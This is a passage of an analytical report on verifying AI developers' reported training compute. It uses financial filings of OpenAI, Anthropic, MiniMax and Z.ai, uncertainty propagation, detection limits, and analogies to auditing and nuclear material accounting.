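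The 12.2 percent is a lower bound because the calculation excludes Hailuo's final runs but still counts the experiments for those runs in the R&D total. Hailuo generated 32.7 percent of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. If Hailuo also used 32.7 percent of R&D compute, final runs for MiniMax's other models would account for about 18 percent of those models' R&D compute.

Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company spending puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. Denain and Wu give almost the same amount for twelve months. Both figures can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing on R&D compute in the last quarter of 2024. If the $142 million covers nine months and MiniMax spent another $25 million to $47 million in that quarter, final training runs took 17 to 19 percent of R&D compute.

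Z.ai's figures are similarly doubtful. Denain and Wu's $216 million covers the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, but Epoch AI gives $183 million for the first half of 2025 alone. That would leave only $33 million for the second half of 2024, so either Z.ai's spending rose more than fivefold in six months or the two figures cover different costs. Denain and Wu count only the fees Z.ai paid to outside computing services. Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment, so its total R&D compute was higher and the share used for final runs was below 12.3 percent.

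Reviewers can settle both questions by checking the listing documents. Epoch AI cites page 423 of MiniMax's prospectus and page 258 of Z.ai's for R&D compute. The exact months matter because a one-quarter error moves MiniMax's share by several percentage points.

The same breakdown gives inference spending:

| | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $53 million | $27 million |
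| R&D compute | $142 million | $183 million |
| Inference compute | $38 million | $9 million |
| Inference as a share of compute | 21% | 5% |

Z.ai's inference share is only 5 percent partly because most of its revenue came from models it installed on customers' own machines. Those customers supplied the chips for inference, so that work isn't included in Z.ai's costs or capacity. The same applies when a developer releases its model weights and other people run the model on their own chips. The reviewer should estimate inference from the work the developer does on its own or rented chips, even if its models are widely used elsewhere.

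Together with OpenAI's figures, these give one year of data for each of three companies. Although OpenAI spent about 35 times as much on R&D compute as MiniMax, final runs took less than half of the R&D compute at all three. That supports the expectation that commercial developers generally use more compute on experiments than on final runs, but three cases are too few to show how far an honest developer might depart from this pattern.

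### OpenAI in 2025

For 2025, Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI had divided its compute "roughly evenly" between R&D and inference, based on reported figures. The leaked accounts give a different split. According to Zitron, OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion during the year:

| Line in OpenAI's accounts | Paid to Microsoft | Paid to all parties |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $10.59 billion | $19.18 billion |
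| Cost of revenue | $6.05 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.53 billion | $5.73 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.04 billion | $1.57 billion |

If the R&D payments bought research compute and the cost-of-revenue payments bought inference, R&D took 64 percent and inference 36 percent. The difference between 36 and 50 percent of the earlier estimate of 7.9 billion H100e-hours for 2025 is about 1.1 billion hours, enough for about 14 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at 35 percent utilisation.

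One possible reason for the gap is where OpenAI records the cost of free users. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's users at around one billion, and most of them pay nothing. Answering their questions takes chips but brings in no subscription revenue, so a company can argue for recording the cost as part of delivering the product (cost of revenue), attracting future subscribers (sales and marketing), or collecting data to improve its models (R&D). Zitron's article doesn't give OpenAI's policy.

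Only $527 million of the payments to Microsoft fall under sales and marketing. Even if all of that went to serving free users, inference's share would rise only from 36 to 38 percent. To reach an even split, another $2 billion or so of the R&D payments would have to be for running models, either for free users or for OpenAI's own staff. That is about a fifth of the R&D payments, which is plausible, but the published figures don't confirm it.

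OpenAI's use of other suppliers could also explain the gap. If they mainly served customers, inference's share of the total would be higher than its share of the Microsoft payments. The cost-of-revenue line limits this explanation because it leaves only $1.45 billion for everyone except Microsoft. Even if all of that bought inference, inference would make up 41 percent of the combined amount, unless OpenAI recorded some inference on another line.

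OpenAI's revenue sharing with Microsoft may push the estimate the other way. The press has long reported that OpenAI gives Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue. That would be up to $2.6 billion of its $13.07 billion revenue in 2025, and none of it would pay for chips. If OpenAI records this payment under cost of revenue, Microsoft received only about $3.4 billion for inference, or 24 percent of the compute payments.

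The payments may include such a fee, because their $17.2 billion total exceeds the $16.3 billion that press reports gave for OpenAI's entire cloud bill, even though OpenAI also used other suppliers. Subtracting a $2.6 billion fee would leave $14.6 billion for Microsoft's chips and, within the reported $16.3 billion, $1.7 billion for the other suppliers. But a slightly low press figure would explain the discrepancy just as well.

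| Assumption about OpenAI in 2025 | Inference share |
|---|---|
| Cost of revenue includes a 20% revenue share | 24% |
| Cost-of-revenue payments are all inference | 36% |
| Sales and marketing payments are inference too | 38% |
| About $2 billion of R&D payments also ran models | 50% |

Audited totals are more reliable than figures from an investor presentation, but the audit doesn't settle the question here. The auditors checked that OpenAI's accounts follow accounting rules, which don't define "inference". A reviewer should use the whole range of 24 to 50 percent until OpenAI publishes its own prospectus or explains how it classifies free use.

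### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, and it has since amended the filing. Tom's Hardware used the October version to work out how the company's compute bill divides in the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
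| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

The 27 percent share for serving paying customers is an upper bound because it counts all of cost of revenue as compute spending, and some of that may have paid for other things, such as support staff. If a quarter of cost of revenue in 2026 went on something other than compute, the share would be about 20 percent. The free-access figure is also an upper estimate. Tom's Hardware subtracted both from the total, so the remainder for training, research and internal use is a lower bound.

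These limits hold only if Anthropic splits its computing bill accurately. The company runs all its chips as one pool, moving them between training, research and customers, and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost. It has a reason to count ambiguous chip hours as research, because investors closely watch gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Moving $500 million from cost of revenue to R&D would have raised its gross margin for the first half of 2026 by three percentage points without changing its total loss.

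Auditors check the split in the annual accounts, though they allow management some judgement. They haven't checked it for 2026. The interim statements in the November amendment are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

When Anthropic's engineers have Claude write code or run experiments, the chips are doing inference, but the accounts put the cost under R&D. Serving and free access together took at most 34 percent of compute in the first half of 2026. If internal use took another 10 percent, total inference could have reached 44 percent. A reviewer can keep internal use under R&D, but adding it to inference as well would count it twice.

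Press figures for the whole of 2025 put inference's share between those of the two half-years. Epoch AI took the figures from reports that Anthropic projected $4.1 billion for training models and a 40 percent gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue, which implies $2.7 billion for inference. Inference would then be 40 percent of the $6.8 billion total, or 37 percent of the $7.33 billion in the prospectus. The prospectus total leaves about $0.5 billion in neither category, some of which could be the cost of serving free users.

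Revenue is a poor guide to inference spending. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its cost of serving customers grew 2.3-fold. Scaling the 2025 serving cost with revenue would have given an estimate of about $14 billion, more than the company spent on all its computing. Anthropic had said that demand exceeded its available compute, so the size of its fleet limited inference as much as demand did.

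### When prices distort the shares

The assumption that an hour of compute costs the same for research as for inference does not hold for Anthropic's third quarter of 2026. About half of the $9.9 billion bill went on short-term compute, which accounted for only about a quarter of the hours, based on the prices assumed in the capacity estimate.

Suppose serving customers took 27 percent of the quarter's spending, the upper limit for the first half. If Anthropic bought the expensive hours for its customers and charged them to cost of revenue, that 27 percent paid for 14 percent of the hours. If customers ran entirely on the cheaper contracts, it paid for 41 percent. If Anthropic charges every use the same average price, it paid for 27 percent. The average is the most natural choice for a single pool of chips, but the published figures don't show which method Anthropic uses.

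The annual figures will have the same problem. Compute and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion over the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), so the third quarter's short-term compute alone was over a quarter of that total. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute in the near term. The first half of 2026 is therefore a better basis for expected shares than the full year will be.

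Anthropic's filing isn't enough to estimate how its R&D compute divides between final training runs and experiments, because that also requires the training compute of the Claude models, which Anthropic hasn't published. A reviewer has to use OpenAI's share or estimate the compute of each Claude run separately.

### Open research projects

Open projects publish more about their development work, and their final runs take a much larger share of the total. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM*, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2022) measured the energy used to develop BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that an international group of researchers trained on a French public supercomputer. The final run used about 433 megawatt-hours, or 37 percent of the roughly 1,163 used by the whole project, which included smaller models and tests.

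The Allen Institute for AI is a non-profit that develops the OLMo models and releases their data and code. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison and colleagues (2025) found that development work on these models had about half the environmental impact of the final training runs, so the final runs made up about two-thirds of the combined impact.

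Both studies measured their own projects directly, so their figures for those projects are more reliable than an outsider's reconstruction of OpenAI's spending. But they measured energy and emissions rather than chip-hours, and a chip waiting for data draws less power than one that is training. Experiments with many pauses therefore take a larger share of chip-hours than of energy, and the final runs' share of chip-hours was probably somewhat below the studies' figures of 37 percent and two-thirds.

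Commercial developers are unlikely to come near these shares. An open project often has a fixed grant of computer time and a single family of models to produce. It can also build on others' published methods, and it has no secret models. A reviewer should question an open project whose final runs took only 10 percent of its compute, though that share would be ordinary at OpenAI.

### Idle chips and failed jobs

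The balance lists lost time separately, but the spending figures already include it. A company that rents a chip also pays for its idle hours, and accountants charge those hours to R&D or cost of revenue. A reviewer who uses the shares above and then subtracts another 10 percent for lost time counts it twice and gets a residual that is too small. Lost time needs a separate estimate only if the reviewer works out inference and experiments from the work itself, for instance from the number of tokens customers used.

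Much of the chip time on shared research clusters appears to go to jobs that don't finish. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon et al., 2019) examines logs of about 96,000 jobs on a Microsoft cluster. Failed jobs used about 18 percent of the chip time, and jobs that users stopped early used another 38 percent. Chips were busy for only about half of the time they were assigned to jobs.

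*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu et al., 2024) examines six months of logs from clusters that Shanghai AI Laboratory used to develop large language models. About 40 percent of jobs failed, and completed jobs used 20 to 30 percent of the chip time.

These percentages overstate the waste. A researcher may stop a job because they already have the result they needed. A long training run may also stop and resume from a saved copy many times, so it appears in the log as a series of unfinished jobs even though almost all the work went into the final model.

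Well-run final training loses much less. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of pre-training its largest Llama 3 model, but the chips still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. For Beam, the share was 77 percent. A reviewer who needs a separate figure can reasonably allow 10 to 25 percent for time lost during a large final run. This allowance excludes failed research jobs, which count as experiments.

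None of these logs shows what share of chips is idle at a large commercial developer. Anthropic has complained that demand exceeds its compute, which suggests that few of its working chips are idle.

### Ranges for a reviewer

Older figures on how companies divided their AI energy use and capacity are of little help for developers of large language models, because much of the work they covered was search, recommendations and advertising. Google reported in 2022 that inference had taken about three-fifths of its machine-learning energy over the preceding three years and training two-fifths. Meta reported in the same year that 70 percent of its AI capacity went to inference, 20 percent to training and 10 percent to experiments.

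The ranges below are judgements based on the figures in this section. They cover the conflicting readings of each company's accounts, but an honest developer could still fall outside them. Serving includes paying customers and free users, and R&D includes inference by the developer's own staff. Both already include lost time.

The rows differ in how much evidence supports them. OpenAI's row uses two years of accounts but only one estimate of the share for final training runs. Anthropic's serving share comes from its prospectus, but its share for final runs is borrowed from OpenAI's row because no better figure is available. MiniMax and Z.ai each have about a year of data, with unresolved questions about their totals. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs publish no separate accounts, so a reviewer has to start from OpenAI's row and widen the ranges.

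The last column is the R&D share multiplied by the final runs' share of R&D, with the two low values multiplied together and the two high values multiplied together. For OpenAI's 7.9 billion hours in 2025, the expected amount for final runs is 0.2 to 1.2 billion hours. That is enough for 2 to 15 runs of 10^26 FLOP at 35 percent utilisation, and fewer at lower utilisation.

| Type of developer | Serving | R&D | Final runs as a share of R&D | Final runs as a share of all compute |
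|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer with a mass consumer product, such as OpenAI | 25–50% | 50–75% | 5–20% | 3–15% |
| Large developer short of compute, such as Anthropic in 2026 | 20–35% | 65–80% | 5–20% (from OpenAI) | 3–16% |
| Smaller developer with its own consumer products, such as MiniMax | 15–30% | 70–85% | 10–30% | 7–26% |
| Smaller developer whose customers mostly run the models themselves, such as Z.ai | 5–15% | 85–95% | 8–20% | 7–19% |
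| Open research project, such as OLMo or BLOOM | 0–10% | 90–100% | 35–70% | 32–70% |

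## How large a discrepancy must be before it means anything

At 35 percent utilisation, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 80 million H100-hours, or 1 percent of the 7.9 billion H100e-hours that OpenAI probably had in 2025. The estimate of OpenAI's fleet at the end of that year could be too high or too low by roughly a quarter. If a reviewer found 80 million unexplained hours, an error of about 1 percent in that estimate would be enough to explain them.

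The reviewer therefore has to work out how large a gap the errors could produce in an honest developer's figures. Capacity, the normal shares and the utilisation rate are all uncertain, and their errors combine.

### How errors combine

Most steps of the check multiply or divide, so their errors multiply too. If the fleet estimate is 10 percent too high and the utilisation rate is also 10 percent too high, the estimated FLOP is 21 percent too high.

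Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. Let σ be the standard deviation of a quantity's natural logarithm. If the errors are independent, their squares add:

**σ² (result) = σ² (first input) + σ² (second input) + …**

A normal distribution has 90 percent of its values within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so a 90 percent interval gives σ = ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 3.29. A share between 5 and 20 percent has a σ of 0.42, and one between 50 and 75 percent has a σ of 0.12. Together they give 0.44, barely more than the larger one alone, so halving the smaller one would hardly reduce the combined σ.

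The rule works only for independent errors. Suppose a developer trained ten models of equal size, and the reviewer knows only that utilisation was probably between 15 and 35 percent. If utilisation varied separately for each model, high and low values would partly offset each other, and the total hours would be uncertain by about 11 percent (one standard deviation). If the same conditions affected every model, the uncertainty would be about 34 percent, the same as for a single model.

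Denain and Wu assumed the second case for both price and utilisation. The truth is probably in between, since a developer's models share engineers and chips but differ in design. Epoch AI takes a middle position for Anthropic's cloud spending, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in the 2024 and 2025 press figures. For OpenAI's power figures, it draws the rounding error separately for each year because the rounding errors are unrelated.

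Shared errors can also help the reviewer by partly canceling out. Suppose a developer had a capacity of 8 billion hours and used 3 billion for inference, but the reviewer estimates its capacity at 10 billion. If the reviewer worked out the 3 billion separately, the remainder is 2 billion too high. If the reviewer estimated inference as 37.5 percent of capacity, the inference figure is also too high, and the remainder is only 1.25 billion too high.

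### Simulating the expected total

In a Monte Carlo calculation, a computer repeats the same sum thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. The spread of the answers shows how uncertain the result is. Here the result is the training compute that a developer like OpenAI should be expected to report for its final runs in 2025:

**expected FLOP = capacity × R&D share × final runs' share of R&D × peak FLOP per hour × utilisation**

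An H100's peak is 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP per hour on 16-bit numbers. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Choose a distribution for each uncertain input. Denain and Wu use lognormal distributions, which suit these inputs because they never fall below zero.
2. Draw one value for each input, for example 7.1 billion hours, an R&D share of 66 percent, a final-run share of 8 percent and 27 percent utilisation.
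3. Apply the drawn utilisation to all of the developer's models. If the calculation is in dollars, do the same with one drawn price.
4. Multiply. These four values give 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP.
5. Repeat 50,000 times.
6. Sort the answers. With 50,000 of them, the 2,500th and the 47,500th mark the ends of the 90 percent interval.

When all the inputs are lognormal and independent, the formula for σ gives the same answer by hand. The table treats the ranges for capacity and the two shares as 90 percent intervals. The ends of the utilisation range are the 10th and 90th percentiles, as in Denain and Wu.

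| Input | Range | σ | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, billion H100e-hours | 5.7 to 9.9 | 0.17 | 9% |
| R&D share of compute | 50% to 75% | 0.12 | 5% |
| Final runs' share of R&D | 5% to 20% | 0.42 | 54% |
| Utilisation | 15% to 35% | 0.33 | 33% |
| Expected FLOP | 1.5 × 10^26 to 1.0 × 10^27 | 0.57 | – |

The middle estimate is 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Less than a tenth of the variance comes from capacity, so counting OpenAI's chips more carefully would hardly narrow the range. More than half comes from the final runs' share of R&D, and for OpenAI that share is based on one estimate for one year. The utilisation range covers pre-training and fine-tuning, so the expected total should be lower if reinforcement learning took many of the hours.

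A full simulation is worth running when a single σ can't describe the uncertainty in an input. For example, there is a small chance that OpenAI's gigawatt figures cover whole buildings.

### The detection limit

The lower end of the interval can serve as the threshold. If OpenAI reported less than 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for 2025, the reviewer would investigate. An honest developer's report would fall below that threshold about 5 percent of the time.

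A developer that omits just enough to reach the threshold has an even chance of escaping detection, because the reviewer's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. To catch the omission 95 percent of the time, the reported total has to be a further 1.645σ below the threshold. The total distance is then 3.29σ, or 1.89, a factor of 6.6. A developer that used 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP would have to report only 0.6 × 10^26. The detection limit with public information is therefore an omission of about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 85 percent of the developer's final training.

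If the same developer left out one run of 10^26 FLOP, it would report 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The check would flag the developer 13 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if it had reported every run.

Even this limit is optimistic because it assumes that the developer's true total is typical for its size. A developer that used 8 × 10^26 FLOP and reported half of that would look normal.

Subtracting hours directly avoids that assumption but gives a far worse detection limit. Even if the reviewer knew every other line of the balance exactly, the 90 percent interval for capacity would still run from 5.7 to 9.9 billion hours. The detection limit is 3.29σ, which equals the full width of that interval if the error is symmetrical, so it would be 4.2 billion hours. That is more than half of OpenAI's estimated capacity for the year, or 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP at 23 percent utilisation, the middle of its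 range.

### What better access to the developer adds

An auditor who sees OpenAI's contracts and invoices might be able to determine the total hours and the split between R&D and serving to within 5 percent each. That would lower the detection limit only from 3.4 × 10^26 to 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, because the records would still not separate the final training runs from experiments.

If the accounts also had a separate line for final runs, accurate to within 10 percent, the limit would be 2.7 × 10^26, and utilisation would be the main uncertainty. Adding the developer's measured utilisation, also accurate to within 10 percent, would lower the limit to 1.1 × 10^26. These accuracy figures are assumptions, and they depend on the developer recording its runs on the right line. A developer could hide a run by recording it as an experiment, so the auditor would have to test how staff classify jobs.

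With full usage records, the reviewer can add up the hours of every job and compare the sum with the hours the installed chips could supply. If the records account for that total to within 0.5 percent either way, the reviewer could miss an omission of up to 79 million hours, or 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 23 percent utilisation. To detect an omission of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, the reviewer would need records that account for the total to within 0.08 percent.

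| What the reviewer has | Detection limit (FLOP) | Chance of flagging an omission of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Public information | 3.4 × 10^26 | 13% |
| Audited spending on R&D and serving, with contract prices | 3.3 × 10^26 | 14% |
| The same, with final runs on a separate line | 2.7 × 10^26 | 22% |
| The same, with measured utilisation | 1.1 × 10^26 | 92% |
| Records of every job | 0.6 × 10^26 | over 99% |

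A reviewer with job records would hardly need the subtraction to find a large run. At 23 percent utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 50,000 H100s for more than three months and appear in a list of the largest jobs. The subtraction is still useful for checking that the records cover every cluster.

### A developer the size of MiniMax

Denain and Wu's reading of MiniMax's prospectus is that the company spent $141 million on R&D compute over twelve months. If final training runs normally take 10 to 30 percent of that spending, chips cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, and utilisation is 15 to 35 percent, the expected total for final runs is 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, with a 90 percent interval of 3.9 × 10^24 to 2.3 × 10^25. The standard deviation of the natural log (σ) is 0.54, about the same as for OpenAI.

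The check is no better in relative terms, because the developer would still have to leave out 83 percent of a typical total before the reviewer could expect to notice. But the smallest omission the reviewer could expect to notice is 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fortieth of the limit for OpenAI. This limit falls to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP with audited final-run costs, contract prices and measured utilisation, and to about 7 × 10^23 FLOP with full job records.

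A single run can take a large part of a small developer's budget. A run that cost $28 million, a fifth of MiniMax's spending on R&D compute, would have used about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at the middle price and utilisation, just over the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Denain and Wu's estimate implies that MiniMax spent about $32 million on all its final runs. If MiniMax had omitted the $28 million run and reported only the other $4 million, the check would almost certainly have flagged the discrepancy.

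A small budget also rules out some runs. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $260 million, nearly twice the $141 million MiniMax spent on R&D compute. Even at the lowest price and highest utilisation in the ranges, the whole $141 million would buy only 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, leaving nothing for experiments.

An omission of 10^25 FLOP could be visible from MiniMax's public accounts, while at OpenAI an omission 30 times larger might not be. This difference matters for regulators because the legal thresholds are the same for every developer.

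### False alarms and missed cases

The reviewer can catch more omissions by accepting more false alarms. The table applies different thresholds to the OpenAI example, with public information only.

| Honest developers flagged | Investigate if the reported total is below | Chance of flagging an omission of 1 × 10^26 | Chance of flagging an omission of 3 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 × 10^26 | 3% | 56% |
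| 5% | 1.5 × 10^26 | 13% | 80% |
| 20% | 2.4 × 10^26 | 37% | 95% |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10^26 | 69% | 99% |

The right row depends on what happens after a flag. A regulator that only sends a letter asking for an explanation might accept a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, while one that publishes its suspicions should want 1 percent or less. A wrongly accused company would also have good reason to stop publishing the figures the check depends on.

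The number of dishonest developers matters too. Suppose a regulator checks 20 developers of this size, and one has left 3 × 10^26 FLOP out of its report. At the 20 percent setting, the regulator can expect about four false alarms along with the real case. At the 5 percent setting, it can expect one false alarm, but it has a one-in-five chance of missing the real case.

The threshold can also depend on how many cases investigators can handle. Svanberg (2025), in *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing*, describes a cut-off that lets internal auditors control how many exceptions a monitoring system sends them. A regulator with two investigators could likewise follow up the two reports that are lowest relative to the compute it expected. Some reports will always rank lowest, even if every developer is honest, so a low rank alone would not show that a developer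 had underreported.

The reviewer should fix the input ranges in advance, along with the threshold. Raising only two inputs, utilisation and the final runs' share of R&D, from the bottom of their ranges to the top increases the expected total from 1.3 × 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. A reviewer who chose the ranges after reading the report could make almost any figure look suspicious or normal.

Later corrections need the same discipline. *Analytical Procedure Results as Substantive Evidence* (Kinney and Haynes, 1990) notes that an auditor who sees an unexpected difference looks for causes that would reduce it and has no reason to look for causes that would increase it. In the paper's example, a company's cost of sales is $10 too low because of a counting error. Labour cost $10 more than expected and materials $10 less. The auditor finds the cheaper materials, accepts them as the explanation,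 and never checks the labour cost, which would have offset the saving on materials and left the $10 difference unexplained. A reviewer who learns that some of OpenAI's chips arrived late should also ask whether any arrived early.

### How often auditors' comparisons catch errors

Accounting researchers have tested analytical review by planting errors in real companies' figures and counting how many it finds. Kinney took 48 months of balances from one company, added errors large enough to matter to its annual accounts, and tried three rules for deciding what to investigate. One rule used percentage changes, another compared each change with its usual variation, and the third used the pattern of changes across several ratios.

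Even these errors did not change three of the four monthly ratios by much compared with their normal variation. The pattern across several ratios did often show which type of error he had planted, but he tested only one company and particular kinds of error.

Loebbecke and Steinbart's (1987) experiment covered more companies, in samples of 38 and 22. They treated 1984 as the year under audit and compared each account with predictions based on the previous four years. Swan (2001), in *The Auditor's Application of Analytical Procedures*, recalculated the results for the simple rule of investigating any account that had changed by more than 10 percent from the previous year. By his figures, the rule missed 45 to 63 percent of material errors, depending on the account, and gave false alarms in 24 to 97 percent of cases. Rules of 5 and 15 percent gave similar results.

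The two columns in Swan's table are probably swapped. For Loebbecke and Steinbart's sales predictions, made with the best of eleven methods for each account, the table gives 16 percent misses and 95 percent false alarms. But the average prediction error for sales was only 5.6 percent, and it would have been at least 9.5 percent if 95 percent of the companies had differed from the prediction by more than 10 percent.

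With the columns swapped, the method missed 95 percent of errors in sales and gave false alarms for 16 percent of companies. This is roughly what one would expect, since an error of 0.1 percent of sales was material and the rule flagged only differences of 10 percent or more. Misses were rarest for the allowance for doubtful accounts, where a material error was 45 percent of the balance. Whether or not the columns are swapped, both kinds of mistake were common, and Loebbecke and Steinbart recommended that auditors not replace other tests with such simple comparisons.

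For sales, the prediction error was therefore about 56 times the error that matters. For a 10^26 run at OpenAI, the capacity estimate alone gives a ratio of about 25. The companies in the experiment may have been unusually hard to predict, since high inflation in the early 1980s may have made their accounts more volatile, as Swan notes. AI developers' spending is even more volatile. OpenAI's cloud bill, for example, grew 2.4-fold in a year.

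Practising auditors have a much better opinion of the method. According to Swan, they have consistently claimed since 1982 that analytical review gives the first sign of more than 40 percent of the errors they find. Both claims can be true, because the auditors' percentage counts only the errors they found. If an audit finds 10 of 50 errors and analytical review gave the first sign of 4 of those 10, the auditors' figure is 40 percent, but the method detected only 8 percent of all the errors.

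Following up a flagged difference can also undo the detection. Kinney and Haynes work through an invented case in which 40 of every 100 audits involve an error too large to accept:

- The comparison clears 5 of those 40 accounts by mistake, which is the 5 percent risk the auditor planned for.
- The auditor investigates the other 35 and accepts an innocent explanation for 15 of them.
- In total, 20 of the 40 wrong accounts pass, so the risk is 20 percent instead of 5.

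Among the 60 audits without such an error, the comparison flags 30, and the auditor correctly explains away 22 or 23 of those. If the auditor rejected every explanation, most flags on honest companies would become false accusations. The detection limits above assume that the auditor never explains away a flagged omission, so the limits in practice are higher.

### Unaccounted plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. For each plant it uses a balance much like the one for chip-hours:

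**material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

The result is almost never exactly zero, since scales and chemical analyses have errors and some material sticks to pipes. Inspectors therefore compare it with its standard deviation. If they accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and want a 95 percent chance of detection, the smallest loss they can detect is again 3.29 standard deviations.

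The smallest loss that a nuclear plant's material balance can detect grows with the amount of material, because measurement errors do. Japan's Rokkasho plant, for example, is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent nuclear fuel a year, of which about 1 percent, or 8 tonnes, is plutonium. The IAEA's standard for such plants assumes a measurement error of about 1 percent, or 80 kilograms, which makes the detection limit for a yearly balance about 260 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so the balance could miss a loss of about 30 bombs' worth.

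Inspectors reduce the problem by closing the balance more often. Each monthly balance covers less plutonium, and random errors partly cancel over the year. The error from an instrument that always reads half a percent high does not cancel, just as a shared error in utilisation does not cancel across a developer's models. The IAEA therefore also relies on seals, cameras and its own measurements inside the plant. A regulator could also balance a developer's compute monthly, which would remove most of the uncertainty about when in the year the developer's chips arrived.

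The size of a discrepancy can depend heavily on the estimate of the expected amount, as it did at Japan's older Tokai plant. In 2003 the Japanese government reported that the plant had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium since 1977 than the spent fuel should have contained, a gap of about 3 percent. Within months officials cut the figure to 59 kilograms, mainly by revising their estimates of how much plutonium had gone into waste or decayed.

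Compute is harder to account for than plutonium. Nearly all the plutonium that enters a reprocessing plant should come out as a product that inspectors can weigh, so even a 3 percent gap stands out. At OpenAI, experiments take up around half of all chip-hours and produce no comparable output to measure. The ranges for experiments are also rough judgements, whereas inspectors can measure an instrument's error by testing it repeatedly against a known standard.

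If a plutonium balance looks wrong, inspectors can also stop the plant, clean out the pipes and weigh the stock again. A reviewer who doubts a compute total can only check records made at the time, such as job logs and electricity meter readings, because past chip use can't be measured again.

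## Comparing the ratios over time and between developers

The detection limits above come from comparing one year's report with a general range for similar developers. A reviewer with several years of reports can also compare a developer's ratios from year to year. Any error the reviewer repeats each year then cancels out, so a change in a ratio can be better evidence than its level.

### Errors that cancel

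Suppose a developer had a computing capacity of 2 billion accelerator-hours in 2025 and 6 billion in 2026. A reviewer estimates this capacity from the developer's cloud bills but assumes too low an hourly price, so both estimates are 25 percent too high. In 2026, the developer also leaves half of its final training compute out of its report.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual capacity (billion hours) | 2.0 | 6.0 | × 3 |
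| Reviewer's estimate (billion hours) | 2.5 | 7.5 | × 3 |
| Reported final runs (billion hours) | 0.2 | 0.3 | × 1.5 |
| Reported runs as a share of actual capacity | 10% | 5% | halved |
| Reported runs as a share of estimated capacity | 8% | 4% | halved |

The reviewer's percentages are wrong for both years, but they fall by half, as the correct ones do. Taken alone, the 4 percent for 2026 is within the normal range for a developer like OpenAI.

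The gain depends on how closely the errors in the two years are related. If σ is the uncertainty of the ratio in one year and ρ is the correlation between the two years' errors, then:

**σ (change) = σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))**

If ρ is 0, the change in the ratio between years is 1.4 times as uncertain as a single year's ratio. At 0.5, the value Epoch AI chose for press figures on Anthropic's spending, the two are equally uncertain, so comparing years gives no advantage. At 0.9, the σ of 0.57 from the OpenAI example drops to about 0.25. The reviewer could then be reasonably sure of detecting a developer that omitted 57 percent of its final training, instead of 85 percent. This assumes that an honest developer's true ratio stays the same from year to year.

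A comparison over time can also miss an omission that stays constant. If a developer leaves out a third of its training compute every year, its ratio is a third too low every year, and the omission affects the trend only in the year it began.

The comparison fails when the reviewer's error changes between periods, as it would have for Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), and Tom's Hardware calculated that it earned $2.08 for each dollar of compute, so it spent about $5.6 billion on compute. In the third quarter it spent $9.9 billion, about half of it on short-term capacity at much higher prices.

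If Anthropic paid a constant $1.50 an hour, its hours rose by 77 percent in one quarter. If short-term capacity cost the $4.50 an hour assumed earlier, and Anthropic used none of it in the second quarter, its hours rose by only about 17 percent. Assuming the second case is right and Anthropic did the same amount of final training in both quarters, a reviewer who kept the old price would calculate that final training's share of capacity fell by over 40 percent, when it fell by about 15 percent.

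### Four ratios to track

| Ratio | Calculation | Effect of an unreported run |
|---|---|---|
| Final-run share of capacity | Hours of reported final runs ÷ available accelerator-hours | Falls |
| Final-run share of research | Cost of reported final runs ÷ spending on R&D compute | Falls |
| Serving share | Cost of serving customers ÷ total compute spending | Rises if the developer records the run as serving, otherwise no change |
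| Relative growth | Growth in reported training FLOP ÷ growth in the fleet | Falls |

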